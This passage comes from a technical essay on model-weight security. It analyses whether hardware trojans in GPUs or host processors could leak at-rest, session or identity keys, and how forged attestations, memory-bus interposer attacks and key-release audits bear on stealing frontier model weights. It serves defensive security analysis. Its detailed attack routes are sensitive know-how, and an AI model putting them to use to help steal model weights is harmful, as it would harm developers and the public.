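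The cost of a hardware trojan supports the objection, though less than it seems to. Building one just to steal a single model from a company with weak passwords would not be worth the money. But RAND argues that the total cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what states will do, because they build capabilities once and use them many times. A trojan in a widely used accelerator could be reused in this way. Once it was in place, stealing another model might require little more than another encrypted file and a way to receive the trojan's signal.

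The objection probably holds for most organizations now. Software attacks are also getting easier, since AI helps attackers find and exploit unknown flaws faster, as Guo and Tomlinson note. An owner who still has break-glass accounts, or one administrator in charge of both files and keys, should fix those before worrying about trojans. The objection gets weaker as the owner's security improves. RAND's SL5 benchmark, for instance, bans any alternative way of retrieving keys, and confidential computing shuts out the cloud company's administrators. An attacker who finds all these routes closed has more reason to attack the hardware.

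### A stolen copy can wait

The owner can't recall a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. If the stolen copy is encrypted, the thief can't use it yet, but the owner can do nothing more to protect it, even by changing the key. The thief can keep the file on an ordinary drive until they can decrypt it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

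In the LastPass theft, for example, the stolen backups included customers' password vaults, and the passwords in them had another layer of encryption that depended on each customer's master password. LastPass didn't have the master passwords, so the thief couldn't take them from the company, but he could keep guessing them indefinitely. Choosing a better master password later didn't protect a vault that had already been stolen. Nobody can guess a random 256-bit key, however, so the holder of a stolen model has to wait for someone to leak the key or for a break in the cryptography.

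Such breaks do happen. In a joint statement with OpenAI in early December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in part of the cryptography used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies name no algorithms in the statement, so it is not evidence that AES or any other particular cipher is weak. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

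The announcement still illustrates why old ciphertext matters. A weakness that has always existed also affects data stolen years ago. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, but that cannot protect files that have already been stolen.

A thief might not need to break AES, the cipher that protects the file. If he also recorded the message in which a key-release service sent out the at-rest key, he could get the key by breaking the method that encrypted that message. Owners concerned about the theft of stored files should therefore also consider the recording of key deliveries.

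A stolen model loses value while the thief waits to decrypt it, because newer models overtake it. A company that wants to sell access to the model may find it nearly worthless after a year or two. A thief who wants it for a dangerous ability, such as help with designing weapons, loses much less by waiting. Either would prefer a trojan that leaks the right key within months to a cryptographic break that may never come.

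## Which key opens which encrypted copy

A thief with an encrypted copy of a model needs the key that decrypts it, but an AI server uses dozens of other keys. The second premise of the key shortcut is that the right key passes through the compromised chip. The argument most often fails at this premise, and whether it does depends on which chip contains the trojan and how the server loads the model.

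### How a model gets into an H100

NVIDIA's H100 is the best-documented case, largely because of outside researchers. NVIDIA publishes overviews of the chip's confidential mode but leaves out many details, and much of the software is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the missing detail in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to the drivers whose code NVIDIA has released, made the closed software use a modified encryption library that recorded its calls, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

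An H100 can't run in confidential mode by itself. It needs a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE large enough for a whole operating system, on an Intel or AMD main processor (the host processor). NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the path of the weights as far as that virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues describe how data gets from there to the GPU. Together they give these steps:

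1. The owner encrypts the weights under the at-rest key and puts the file in storage.
2. The virtual machine starts and sends attestations from the host processor and the GPU to the key-release service.
3. If the attestations pass, the service sends the at-rest key to the virtual machine.
4. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.
5. NVIDIA's driver software, also in the virtual machine, encrypts the weights again under a session key that it shares with the GPU.
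6. The driver puts the result in a staging buffer, an area of unprotected memory that the GPU can read.
7. A copy engine, a unit of the GPU that moves data, fetches the weights from the buffer and decrypts them into a protected region of GPU memory.
8. The GPU runs the model on the readable weights.

The second encryption is necessary because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. The weights therefore have to go through memory that the machine's operator can also read, and then over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, where someone could attach equipment to record them.

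The evidence for steps 5 to 7 is partly indirect. CUDA, the NVIDIA software that moves large blocks of data, is closed. Gu and colleagues saw it request the copy engines' keys, but they call their account of what it does with them "reasoned speculation". A later measurement supports them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, moved 8.25 gibibytes (about 8.9 billion bytes) out of a B200, a newer chip, while watching the decryption routine on the host processor. They counted 17,505 calls, which together handled 8.44 gibibytes. So software on the host processor does seem to handle the encryption of bulk data. Neither team followed an actual encrypted model from storage to GPU, but NVIDIA's own description leaves little room for another route. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*,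 write that everything entering or leaving the GPU in this mode must be encrypted. (Hopper is the H100's generation and Blackwell the B200's.)

### One handshake and 44 keys

The session keys come from a handshake between the driver and the GPU, which follows an industry protocol called SPDM. At its center is a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a way for two parties to agree on a secret while someone listens. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The GPU picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises what it received to the power of its own secret number:

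S = (gᵇ)ᵃ mod p = (gᵃ)ᵇ mod p

Both get the same S, but an eavesdropper who saw the two messages can't feasibly compute it. Modern versions use operations on elliptic curves instead of powers, but the logic is the same.

The result is a master secret, from which both sides compute their working keys:

Kᵢ = KDF(master secret, labelᵢ)

A key-derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that uses a master secret to produce an unrelated-looking key for each label. Someone who learns one key can't work out the master secret or the other keys. But someone who learns the master secret can compute every key, since the labels aren't secret.

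Gu and colleagues list 44 derived keys on the H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| System processor, which manages the GPU | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| Secure processor, which handles security tasks | Work sent by applications (2), work sent by the driver (2), commands to erase memory (2) | 6 |
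| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for applications and the driver (8 × 2 × 2) | 32 |

Only eight of these 44 keys normally matter to someone trying to steal the weights. They encrypt application data going into the GPU, one for each copy engine. Having many keys doesn't protect the owner much, because if each is 256 bits long, all 44 total 11,264 bits, which a channel of one bit per second could send in a little over three hours. The master secret is shorter than that total, so it would take even less time to send.

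The at-rest key and the wrapping key aren't on the list because the GPU doesn't need them. The host processor has already removed the encryption they control.

### What a trojan in the GPU could leak

A trojan in an H100 could therefore access the readable weights and the session secrets, but not the at-rest key. Only the session secrets are small enough to send through a slow hidden channel, and they can't decrypt the stored file. The trojan therefore doesn't help a thief who has copied a backup or picked up a discarded drive.

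It couldn't simply fetch the at-rest key from the host processor's memory either. The processor lets the GPU read only pages the virtual machine has marked as shared, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say this restriction is partly meant to protect against a malicious GPU.

But the session secrets do decrypt one copy of the weights, the one in the traffic between the host processor and the GPU while the model was loading. Someone who recorded that traffic has an encrypted copy, just like someone who stole the file, but the recording is much harder to use, for three reasons.

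A thief has to be recording when the model loads, because that is normally the only time the weights cross the link. Most of the later traffic is users' requests and the model's answers.

The recorded traffic also has to come from the same session as the leaked secret, because each session uses different keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the session keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, and that the next handshake uses new random numbers.

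Each GPU also has its own session. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, needs at least 20 of them for the weights alone. Each GPU gets only its share of the weights, so the thief would need a recording and a leaked secret for each of the 20 shares. Leaking 20 keys of 256 bits takes only 85 minutes at one bit per second, but all 20 chips have to leak and someone has to receive every signal. If the owner runs many identical groups of servers, the thief could combine shares from different groups, provided they divide the model in the same way. For a model that fits on one GPU, the thief needs only one secret.

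These conditions rule out most thieves but are much less of an obstacle to whoever operates the machine. A cloud company, or a customer running the model on his own premises, controls the host's operating system and can read the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues read buffers of this kind from the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. They were studying control messages, and found the contents encrypted but much of the surrounding metadata readable. An operator can also make the virtual machine load the weights again by restarting it. He may have the encrypted file too, but he wouldn't need it on an H100.

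So the second premise fails for an outsider who has a stolen file and a trojan in the GPU, but it can hold for an operator who has a recording and the same trojan.

### The host processor

A trojan in the host processor would be much more useful to the outsider. The processor receives the at-rest key in step 3 and uses it in readable form in step 4. It also handles the readable weights, the driver's copies of the session keys, and the temporary private key that decrypts the key-release service's message. With a leaked at-rest key, the outsider could decrypt the stored file and every backup and couriered disk encrypted under the same key.

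He would also need only one compromised host processor. According to NVIDIA, Hopper's multi-GPU mode gives eight GPUs to one virtual machine, so a model that needs 20 H100s needs at least three virtual machines. If the whole file uses the same at-rest key, each machine receives that key. A popular model runs on far more machines, and a leak from any one of them is enough. Stealing the model through GPU sessions would instead require a leak for every share of the weights.

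An attacker trying to steal the key from servers of this type would probably prefer a trojan in the Intel or AMD host processor to one in the GPU. The host processors therefore deserve at least as much testing as the GPUs, although they do little of the AI work.

The processor needs the at-rest key only while it decrypts the file, and good software erases the key afterwards. Erasing it shortens the time in which other software could steal it, but protects less against a trojan, which only needs to copy the 32-byte key once and can send it later.

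The H100 does not require the owner to load a model this way. A GPU can run AES, so an engineer could reduce the host processor's work by sending the GPU both the encrypted file and the at-rest key. A trojan in the GPU would then have access to the key the thief needs. There seems to be little reason to decrypt the file on the GPU, since Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for encrypted transfers to one B200, enough to fill its 183 gigabytes of usable memory in about 18 seconds. The owner can forbid decrypting the file on the GPU, but has to check that the software complies.

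### An accelerator that holds the owner's keys

Some accelerators are meant to decrypt the owner's files themselves. The published example is an experimental extension of the IPU, an AI chip made by the British company Graphcore. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes the design, which is meant to protect a model even when the host processor has no TEE. Such a host can't be trusted with the at-rest key, so the key has to go to the accelerator.

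In their design, the owner encrypts the program and the starting weights on his own secure machines, then uploads them to the server. A security chip on the accelerator board sends an attestation. If the owner accepts it, he and the security chip carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange and derive a wrapping key w from the result:

w = KDF(x · Y) = KDF(y · X)

Here x and y are the secret numbers of the owner and the chip, and X and Y are the public values they exchange. The formula omits some public values also used in the calculation. The owner encrypts his file keys with w and sends the encrypted keys to the security chip. The chip decrypts them and loads them into AES engines inside the IPU, between the PCIe connection and the memory. The host passes along encrypted blocks of up to a kilobyte, and the engines decrypt them as they arrive.

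The keys inside the IPU are therefore the owner's own, and they decrypt the files he uploaded. A thief who has a copy of those files and a trojan in the IPU doesn't have to record any traffic. The second premise of the key shortcut holds, and the server's operator has the encrypted files on his disks.

Training puts more keys of this kind in the accelerator. The IPU regularly saves checkpoints to the host's memory and finally writes out the finished model, all of it encrypted. The security chip computes the keys from nonces, random numbers that the participants supply:

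checkpoint key = KDF(nonces, "ck")

final-model key = KDF(nonces, "m")

The final-model key protects the most valuable file, and the key is inside the accelerator before anyone has stored that file. On an H100, a checkpoint would return to the virtual machine encrypted with a session key, and the host processor would then encrypt it for storage.

Vaswani and colleagues expect participants to encrypt their data under a new key, and the checkpoint key changes each time a job resumes. A key leaked from one job would open any copy of the files that the owner uploaded for that job, but not an older backup encrypted under a different key.

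Another weakness of the prototype is that its security chip is separate from the IPU. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that someone with physical access could steal the keys as they cross the board. They propose moving the security functions onto the IPU, which would remove the exposed connection, but the owner's keys would still end up in the accelerator.

They assume that attackers control manufacturing and assembly after the design is finished, and they include defenses against counterfeit firmware and stolen device secrets. But they trust the finished chip packages to keep secrets, so their defenses don't cover a trojan in the circuits.

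The same IPU could work more like an H100. Vaswani and colleagues describe pairing it with a host processor that has a TEE, where software would decrypt the incoming data and re-encrypt it with fresh keys. The accelerator would then hold only temporary keys. A buyer therefore can't tell from the chip model alone whether a trojan in the accelerator can reach an at-rest key, because that depends on the whole system.

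The IPU work demonstrates, on a development board using small image classifiers, that an accelerator can decrypt the owner's files with little loss of speed. The overhead was 3% for the largest model tested. This isn't evidence that anyone runs a frontier model this way.

### Other keys in the server

A large model's GPUs also exchange data with each other, mainly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted, so a thief who could tap the link wouldn't need a key. Blackwell encrypts it. A GPU-to-GPU key is usually a poor way to get the weights, though, because GPUs answering users mostly exchange intermediate results rather than weights. During training, each GPU often stores part of the weights and repeatedly collects the rest from the other GPUs, so a recording of the links could contain the whole model.

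Network keys protect data that travels between machines. When a server fetches the weights from storage, the file inside the network traffic is normally still encrypted under the at-rest key. A thief who leaked the network key and recorded the traffic would get only the same encrypted file he could have taken from storage. But if machines exchange weights during training with only network encryption, the network key is enough to read them.

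The host processor also encrypts the memory of each confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues explain that each virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and a circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips. A copy of that memory made during loading could contain part of the weights and the at-rest key, so someone with the copy and the memory-encryption key could recover the at-rest key and use it to decrypt the stored file. A trojan in the host processor would rarely need to do this, since the at-rest key is also in the processor. The H100's own memory holds the weights in readable form, and NVIDIA relies on the chip package to protect them.

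| Key | Where it is in readable form | How long it lasts | What it opens | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-rest key | Key-management system; host processor during loading (H100); accelerator (IPU without a host TEE) | Until the owner re-encrypts, but indefinitely for copies already taken | Stored file, backups and couriered disks under that key | Any one of those copies |
| Wrapping key | Key-management service or hardware security module | Until the owner replaces it | The wrapped at-rest key | The wrapped key and the encrypted file |
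| Processor-to-GPU session keys | Host processor and GPU | Until the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets | Recorded traffic to one GPU | A recording of the loading, and the same for every other share of the weights |
| GPU-to-GPU keys | The GPUs (Blackwell and later) | One session | Recorded traffic between GPUs | A tap on the link, usually during training |
| Network keys | Network card or host processor at each end | One connection or session | Recorded network traffic | The recording, and the at-rest key if the file inside is encrypted |
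| Memory-encryption key | Host processor | While the virtual machine runs | A copy of the virtual machine's memory | A copy made while the weights or the at-rest key were there |

The table omits the identity key because that key authenticates the chip and doesn't encrypt the weights, though a thief could misuse it in other ways.

### Blackwell and Rubin

So far, data enters Blackwell GPUs by the same route as on the H100. The B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 received data through staging buffers, and the host processor did the encryption. A trojan in a B200 would have access to session secrets and readable weights, as on an H100, and also to the new NVLink keys.

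A planned change called Trusted I/O could weaken this separation. It is a set of standards that let a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. It removes the staging buffer and the software encryption, which makes transfers faster and leaves less data exposed by mistake. It improves security against a hostile operator.

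Direct access may give weaker protection than a staging buffer against a trojan in the GPU. With a staging buffer, the GPU can read only what the driver puts there. With direct access, a GPU that has passed attestation can read whatever private memory the host processor makes available to it, and a GPU with a trojan can pass attestation. If that memory includes the at-rest key, the trojan could read it. The processor still controls which pages the GPU can reach, so the owner could keep the key out of those pages or erase it before connecting the GPU. The owner has to take these steps deliberately, whereas a staging buffer keeps the GPU out of private memory by default.

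Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still supported only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026, and more support is planned.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, ties the GPU and host processor together more closely. NVIDIA describes a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of its own Vera host processors as a single security domain. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every connection among them. Each Vera processor shares memory with two GPUs over a fast direct link. NVIDIA doesn't specify in that description which chip decrypts a stored model, or whether a GPU can read the memory that holds the at-rest key. The host processor probably still does the decrypting, since NVIDIA's published key-release design delivers the key to software running there. But it is unwise to assume without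 checking that the H100's separation between GPU and at-rest key carries over to Rubin.

In an H100 server, Intel or AMD designs the host processor, so an attacker who has infiltrated only NVIDIA can reach the GPU but not the chip that handles the at-rest key. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA designs both chips, so the same attacker could reach both.

The network card may also hold a storage key. In its account of the Vera Rubin platform, NVIDIA says the ConnectX-9 card has hardware for encrypting stored data, along with encryption for network traffic between GPUs. If an owner relied on the card alone to encrypt his storage, a trojan in the card could leak a key that opens the stored weights. If he also encrypted the weights file before storing it, the card's key would remove only the outer layer of encryption, and the thief would still need the at-rest key.

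## Leaking a chip's identity key instead of a data key

A trojan in an H100 can't leak the at-rest key, because that key doesn't normally reach the GPU. But if the chip takes part in attestation, the trojan might leak its private identity key, which is typically 256 or 384 bits long. Anyone who holds this key can sign attestations in the chip's name, and a key-release service that accepts a forged attestation will send the at-rest key to the thief. At one bit per second, a 384-bit identity key takes six minutes and 24 seconds to leak.

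Leaking the identity key is the strongest variant of the key shortcut, because the at-rest key no longer has to pass through the compromised chip, and the chip doesn't have to be near the model. The identity key exists from manufacture, so a trojan could leak it during factory testing or shipping, before the buyer puts the chip in a shielded room. It also stays the same when the owner changes the at-rest key, so the thief can use it to get the new one too.

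A thief with a leaked at-rest key can decrypt a stolen file without contacting the owner. An identity key only signs, so a thief who has only that key can't decrypt a key delivery he recorded earlier. He has to pose as the chip and request the key from the owner's service, which can refuse the request and will probably log it.

### How an NVIDIA GPU proves what it is

The proof depends on a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. Gu and colleagues traced the chain on the H100, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the key release at the end of it:

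1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the GPU's secure processor can read the private key.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key.
3. The GPU signs a certificate for the attestation key with its identity key.
4. A verifier, usually software in the confidential virtual machine, collects five certificates that lead from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case a compromised driver supplies a fake one.
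5. The verifier asks an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
6. The GPU sends a report with 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key. The verifier compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.
7. The key-release service checks the attestation evidence against the model owner's policy and releases the at-rest key.

Step 2 makes a leaked attestation key less valuable than a leaked identity key:

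attestation key = KDF(built-in secret, firmware measurements)

New firmware produces a different attestation key, so the old one becomes useless once the owner requires the new version. But a thief with the identity key can generate an attestation key, sign a certificate for it and report whatever firmware the owner requires.

AMD's server processors use a chain of hashes for a similar purpose:

s₂₅₅ = root seed,  sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

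Firmware with security version v gets a signing key that depends on s_v. Because H is a one-way function, that firmware can compute the values for older versions but not for newer ones, so someone who breaks into old firmware can't sign for new firmware. This protection depends on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. They exploited a flaw in the permanent boot code of the chip's security processor to run their own firmware. With the seed, they could forge attestations for any firmware version.

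The attack requires full control of the host and its firmware, which a dishonest cloud operator has. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. This reason is weak because the hash chain is meant to protect attestations for new firmware even from someone who can run code on an old version.

### What an impostor still needs

A GPU's signature isn't enough to get the at-rest key. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters of servers, treats the host processor as the anchor of trust and checks its attestation together with the GPU's. Asad and Grunseid describe the same pairing on Intel's TDX. An impostor therefore needs attestations for both chips, with approved measurements and certificates that the vendors haven't revoked. The attestations have to be fresh, which a verifier can ensure by sending a random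 number for the chip to sign. The impostor also has to reach the service and pass any other login it requires.

The thief also needs the certificates of the chip whose key leaked. They aren't secret, since the chip gives them to anyone who verifies it, but if the thief can't request them, the trojan would have to send them. Sending a kilobyte of certificates would take a little over two hours at one bit per second.

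A thief with the host processor's identity key can forge the entire processor attestation. He can claim to run the approved virtual machine and include his own public key, which the service then uses to encrypt the at-rest key. He can try to satisfy the GPU attestation with a genuine report from a GPU he has bought or rented.

A GPU's identity key is harder to exploit. The thief needs a genuine processor running the approved virtual machine, and the at-rest key goes into that machine, where he can't read it. But the virtual machine then decrypts the weights and sends them to whatever device has proved it is the GPU. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the GPU signs its firmware measurement together with its Diffie-Hellman values, so a fake GPU with the leaked identity key could also agree on the session key and use it to decrypt the weights it receives.

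This seems to follow from the protocol, but no one has published a demonstration. The fake GPU would have to behave enough like an H100 to work with NVIDIA's driver, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on just one of the channels between the driver and the GPU. The fake would also receive only one GPU's share of a large model each time the model loaded.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

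Three physical attacks published in 2025, none of which used a hardware trojan, show what happens when attestation secrets leak. In each one, researchers with access to a server put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

Server processors encrypt their TEEs' memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted block. An eavesdropper can build a dictionary of these blocks and recognize them when they come up again. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier design for PCs was stronger, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte.

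WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, used this to recover an attestation key from SGX, an Intel TEE that protects single programs. Intel's 2025 security notice *TEE.fail* says that WireTap and the second attack, Battering RAM, concerned third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment.

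The researchers also used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private data, and received the secret seed that its nodes share. A thief would attack an AI developer's key-release service in nearly the same way.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham, changes memory traffic instead of only reading it. Its interposer makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. According to Intel (2025), this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. Keysight (2025) says the interposers in the two attacks cost between $50 and $1,000.

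TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5 memory and to TDX, the Intel TEE that hosts confidential virtual machines for GPUs. On fifth-generation Xeon machines that Intel's checks rated fully up to date, Chuang and colleagues recovered the provisioning certification key, which is used to certify a machine's attestation keys. They used it to sign their own attestation keys, which let them forge any SGX or TDX attestation. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report recovering AMD's attestation key.

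The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own while running a language-model application with no TEE protection. The GPU check is only as trustworthy as the software that performs it, and when the processor attestation is forged, nobody can tell what that software is.

Intel replied that its TEEs still aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this type, and according to Chuang and colleagues it can't fix the memory encryption with an update. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware changes, according to the Ritual engineer's overview. NVIDIA also says its key-release design doesn't protect against physical attacks or side channels.

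The attacks are good evidence that a leaked identity key can expose the secrets that attestation protects, but not that a trojan could leak such a key. They also weaken the case for building a trojan in one way, because an attacker can buy a Xeon server, extract its identity key and pose as a genuine machine. If a key-release service accepts any genuine Intel processor, he has no reason to put a trojan in the owner's hardware. He could also steal identity keys from the manufacturer, which knows a chip's attestation key or the secret behind it (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

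### Accepting only known chips

The obvious defense is for the service to accept only chips that the owner has registered. Several blockchain networks added lists of registered chips after the 2025 attacks. In Sakurai's design, the organization that runs the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier performs the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier matches the certificate. This check adds about five milliseconds on Intel machines. A key stolen from another machine fails because the vendor's certificate ties it to that machine's identifier.

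Intel is standardizing something similar. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. According to the Ritual engineer, Microsoft and Amazon already sign for their machines, but Google had no such signature for its ordinary confidential virtual machines. He writes that he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data center.

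An allow-list stops an attacker who buys his own server. He would need the identity key of a registered chip, but that chip is in a guarded building where he can't attach an interposer. A trojan in the chip could leak the key, which would let him forge an attestation with an identifier on the list. If the trojan is part of the chip's design, every chip of that type on the list has it. Sakurai excludes hardware compromised in the supply chain from its scope and makes the organization responsible for what it buys.

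Owners can make the list stricter by recording which GPUs belong with which host processor. A thief with a leaked GPU identity key would then also need the matching processor, and a thief with a leaked processor key would need a report from a matching GPU. On an H100 server, the thief would probably have to compromise chips from two companies. Pairing would help less in a Vera Rubin rack, where NVIDIA makes both chips.

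### Tying the key to a place

An owner can also release keys only to servers at a particular site. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) does this with a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that records what a server loaded when it started and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its buildings. In the version for customers who rent a whole server, the confidential virtual machine includes a fingerprint of a TPM-backed signing key in its attestation, so a verifier can tell that the virtual machine and the TPM are on the same server.

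This protects against a trojan better than an allow-list does, because a trojan in the processor doesn't have the TPM's key. The thief could forge the processor's half, but he would still need a fresh signature from a TPM at the site, which would probably require breaking into the server's software. Rezabek and colleagues don't claim this, since they assume that nobody has tampered with the processor or the TPM before delivery. Their version for ordinary cloud customers is weaker because it uses a virtual TPM, which is software that the provider runs, so it depends on the provider's honesty.

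A simpler approach is to put the key-release service on a network that outsiders can't reach, such as the weight enclaves in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. An impostor would have to work from a machine inside the enclave and then get the at-rest key out. Neither method helps much if the thief is a customer who has the developer's model installed at his own site, because he is already in the right place and on the right network.

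### Revoking and auditing

Revocation works only if someone notices the leak. A chip whose identity key has leaked keeps working normally, so there may be no sign of trouble until the thief uses the key. Even then, Sakurai points out, the owner has to report the problem to the vendor and wait for it to act, which is why the design lets organizations revoke their own certificates. Intel's ownership statements expire but have no built-in way to be revoked. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, but Intel's software defaults to five years.

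Revocation also can't take back an at-rest key that the service has already sent. If the trojan is in a whole product line, the owner can't revoke every affected chip without shutting down the machines that run the model.

Replacing the identity is sometimes possible. In a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod raises the possibility that someone extracts a processor's key months or years before installation and uses it later. Intel's factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and invalidates old ownership statements, which should help against a key stolen before delivery. But a trojan still in the chip could leak the new key too. On an NVIDIA GPU, the identity key is permanent, so revocation is the only option.

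The thief's main weakness is that he has to request the data key, and an audit can catch that request. NVIDIA's design makes the key-release authority responsible for auditing releases. If each log entry identifies the chip, the owner can look for a release to a server that wasn't starting up, or for one chip that appears in two places. These checks have to be automatic, because an owner with 1,000 servers that each restart once a week has about 143 legitimate releases a day, and nobody reading the log would notice one more.

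From an audit that runs afterwards, the owner learns only that the model has probably been stolen. The owner would do better to check before each release that their scheduling system has just started that server, and to allow only one release per start. An impostor who requested the release first would use it up, and the real server's failure to load the model would raise an alarm.

### The damage compared with one session key

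A leaked processor identity key can expose the whole we file of weights, every other copy encrypted under the same at-rest key, and any later model that the owner releases to that chip. A session key leaked from an H100 exposes at most one GPU's share of the weights, which is about a twentieth of a model the size of Kimi K3.

| Leaked secret | What the thief can get | What else he needs | How long it stays useful | Does he have to contact the key-release service? |
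|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session key | One GPU's share of the weights | A recording of that GPU's traffic during loading | Indefinitely, but only for that recording | No |
| GPU identity key | One GPU's share each time the model loads | The encrypted file, an accepted processor and a convincing fake GPU | Until NVIDIA or the owner revokes it | Yes, through a genuine virtual machine |
| Processor identity key | The at-rest key, and later ones | An encrypted copy and an acceptable GPU attestation | Until revocation or a reset | Yes |

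A session key still has one advantage for the thief, because the owner can refuse a suspicious request for the at-rest key but can't stop a thief who has the session key from decrypting traffic they have already recorded.

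## What published trojans have leaked

To steal an at-rest key, a session key or an identity key, the trojan has to get a few hundred bits out of the chip, and someone has to receive them. This is the third premise of the key shortcut, and it has the longest experimental record. Researchers have built trojans that leak cryptographic keys since about 2009, while the trojan by Barbaza and colleagues that leaks a model's weights is recent. *A Novel Tampering Attack on AES Cores with Hardware Trojans* (2020) sorts the earlier designs into those that send the key through a chip's ordinary outputs and those that use side channels such as its power use.

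### Leaks through power use

A trojan can send a bit by drawing a little extra power for one value and none for the other. Lin, Burleson and Paar (2009), in *MOLES*, designed a trojan of this kind with fewer than 50 gates and attached it to an AES circuit. They tested it in a computer model of a 45-nanometer chip but didn't manufacture it.

The signal is weaker than the random variation in the chip's power use, so someone who simply watches the power won't see it. The trojan spreads each bit over many clock cycles in a pattern that its maker knows, and the maker recovers the bit by averaging. If the signal has strength s and the noise in each measurement has a typical size σ, averaging N measurements reduces the noise to σ ÷ √N. To make the signal five times as large as the remaining noise, the receiver needs

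N = (5σ ÷ s)²

Recovering one bit from a signal a hundredth the size of the noise takes 250,000 measurements. At a million measurements per second, a 256-bit key takes 64 seconds and a terabyte of weights takes about 63,000 years.

In *Trojan Side Channels* (2009), Lin, Kasper and colleagues tested a related design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. They connected the trojan to the part of AES that prepares the key, and could pick out the correct value for part of the key after 20,000 power recordings. The trojan mixes the key with certain bits of the data, and only someone who knows which bits can read the leak. A 16-bit version has about 2¹¹⁰ possible choices of bits.

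A tester who can set the key can test for the kind of trojan that spreads its signal. He changes one bit of the key, averages many recordings and looks for a difference. Lin, Kasper and colleagues proposed this test but left later experiments to establish how hard detection is.

Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, went as far as testing a manufactured chip, with trojans in four cipher circuits: two for AES and two for PRESENT, a cipher for small devices. The trojans worked in all 25 samples. But the researchers read only eight bits of the key, two at a time. They did this with a very sensitive ammeter on the power supply, while the other cipher circuits were off.

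Adding all four trojans to the finished layout took an hour and 11 minutes of computer time. That doesn't include finding the right place in the layout, which depends on the attacker's skill and would probably take much longer on an accelerator. The trojans fitted into empty space and didn't change the results of any calculation, so functional tests couldn't find them. Perez and Pagliarini think someone who took the chip apart layer by layer would probably find them.

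### A chip that broadcasts its key

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2017) gave the most complete demonstration in *Silicon Demonstration of Hardware Trojan Design and Detection in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*. They manufactured 40 chips, each with an AES circuit and a radio transmitter. Their two trojans leaked the whole 128-bit key with every 128-bit block of encrypted data that the chip sent.

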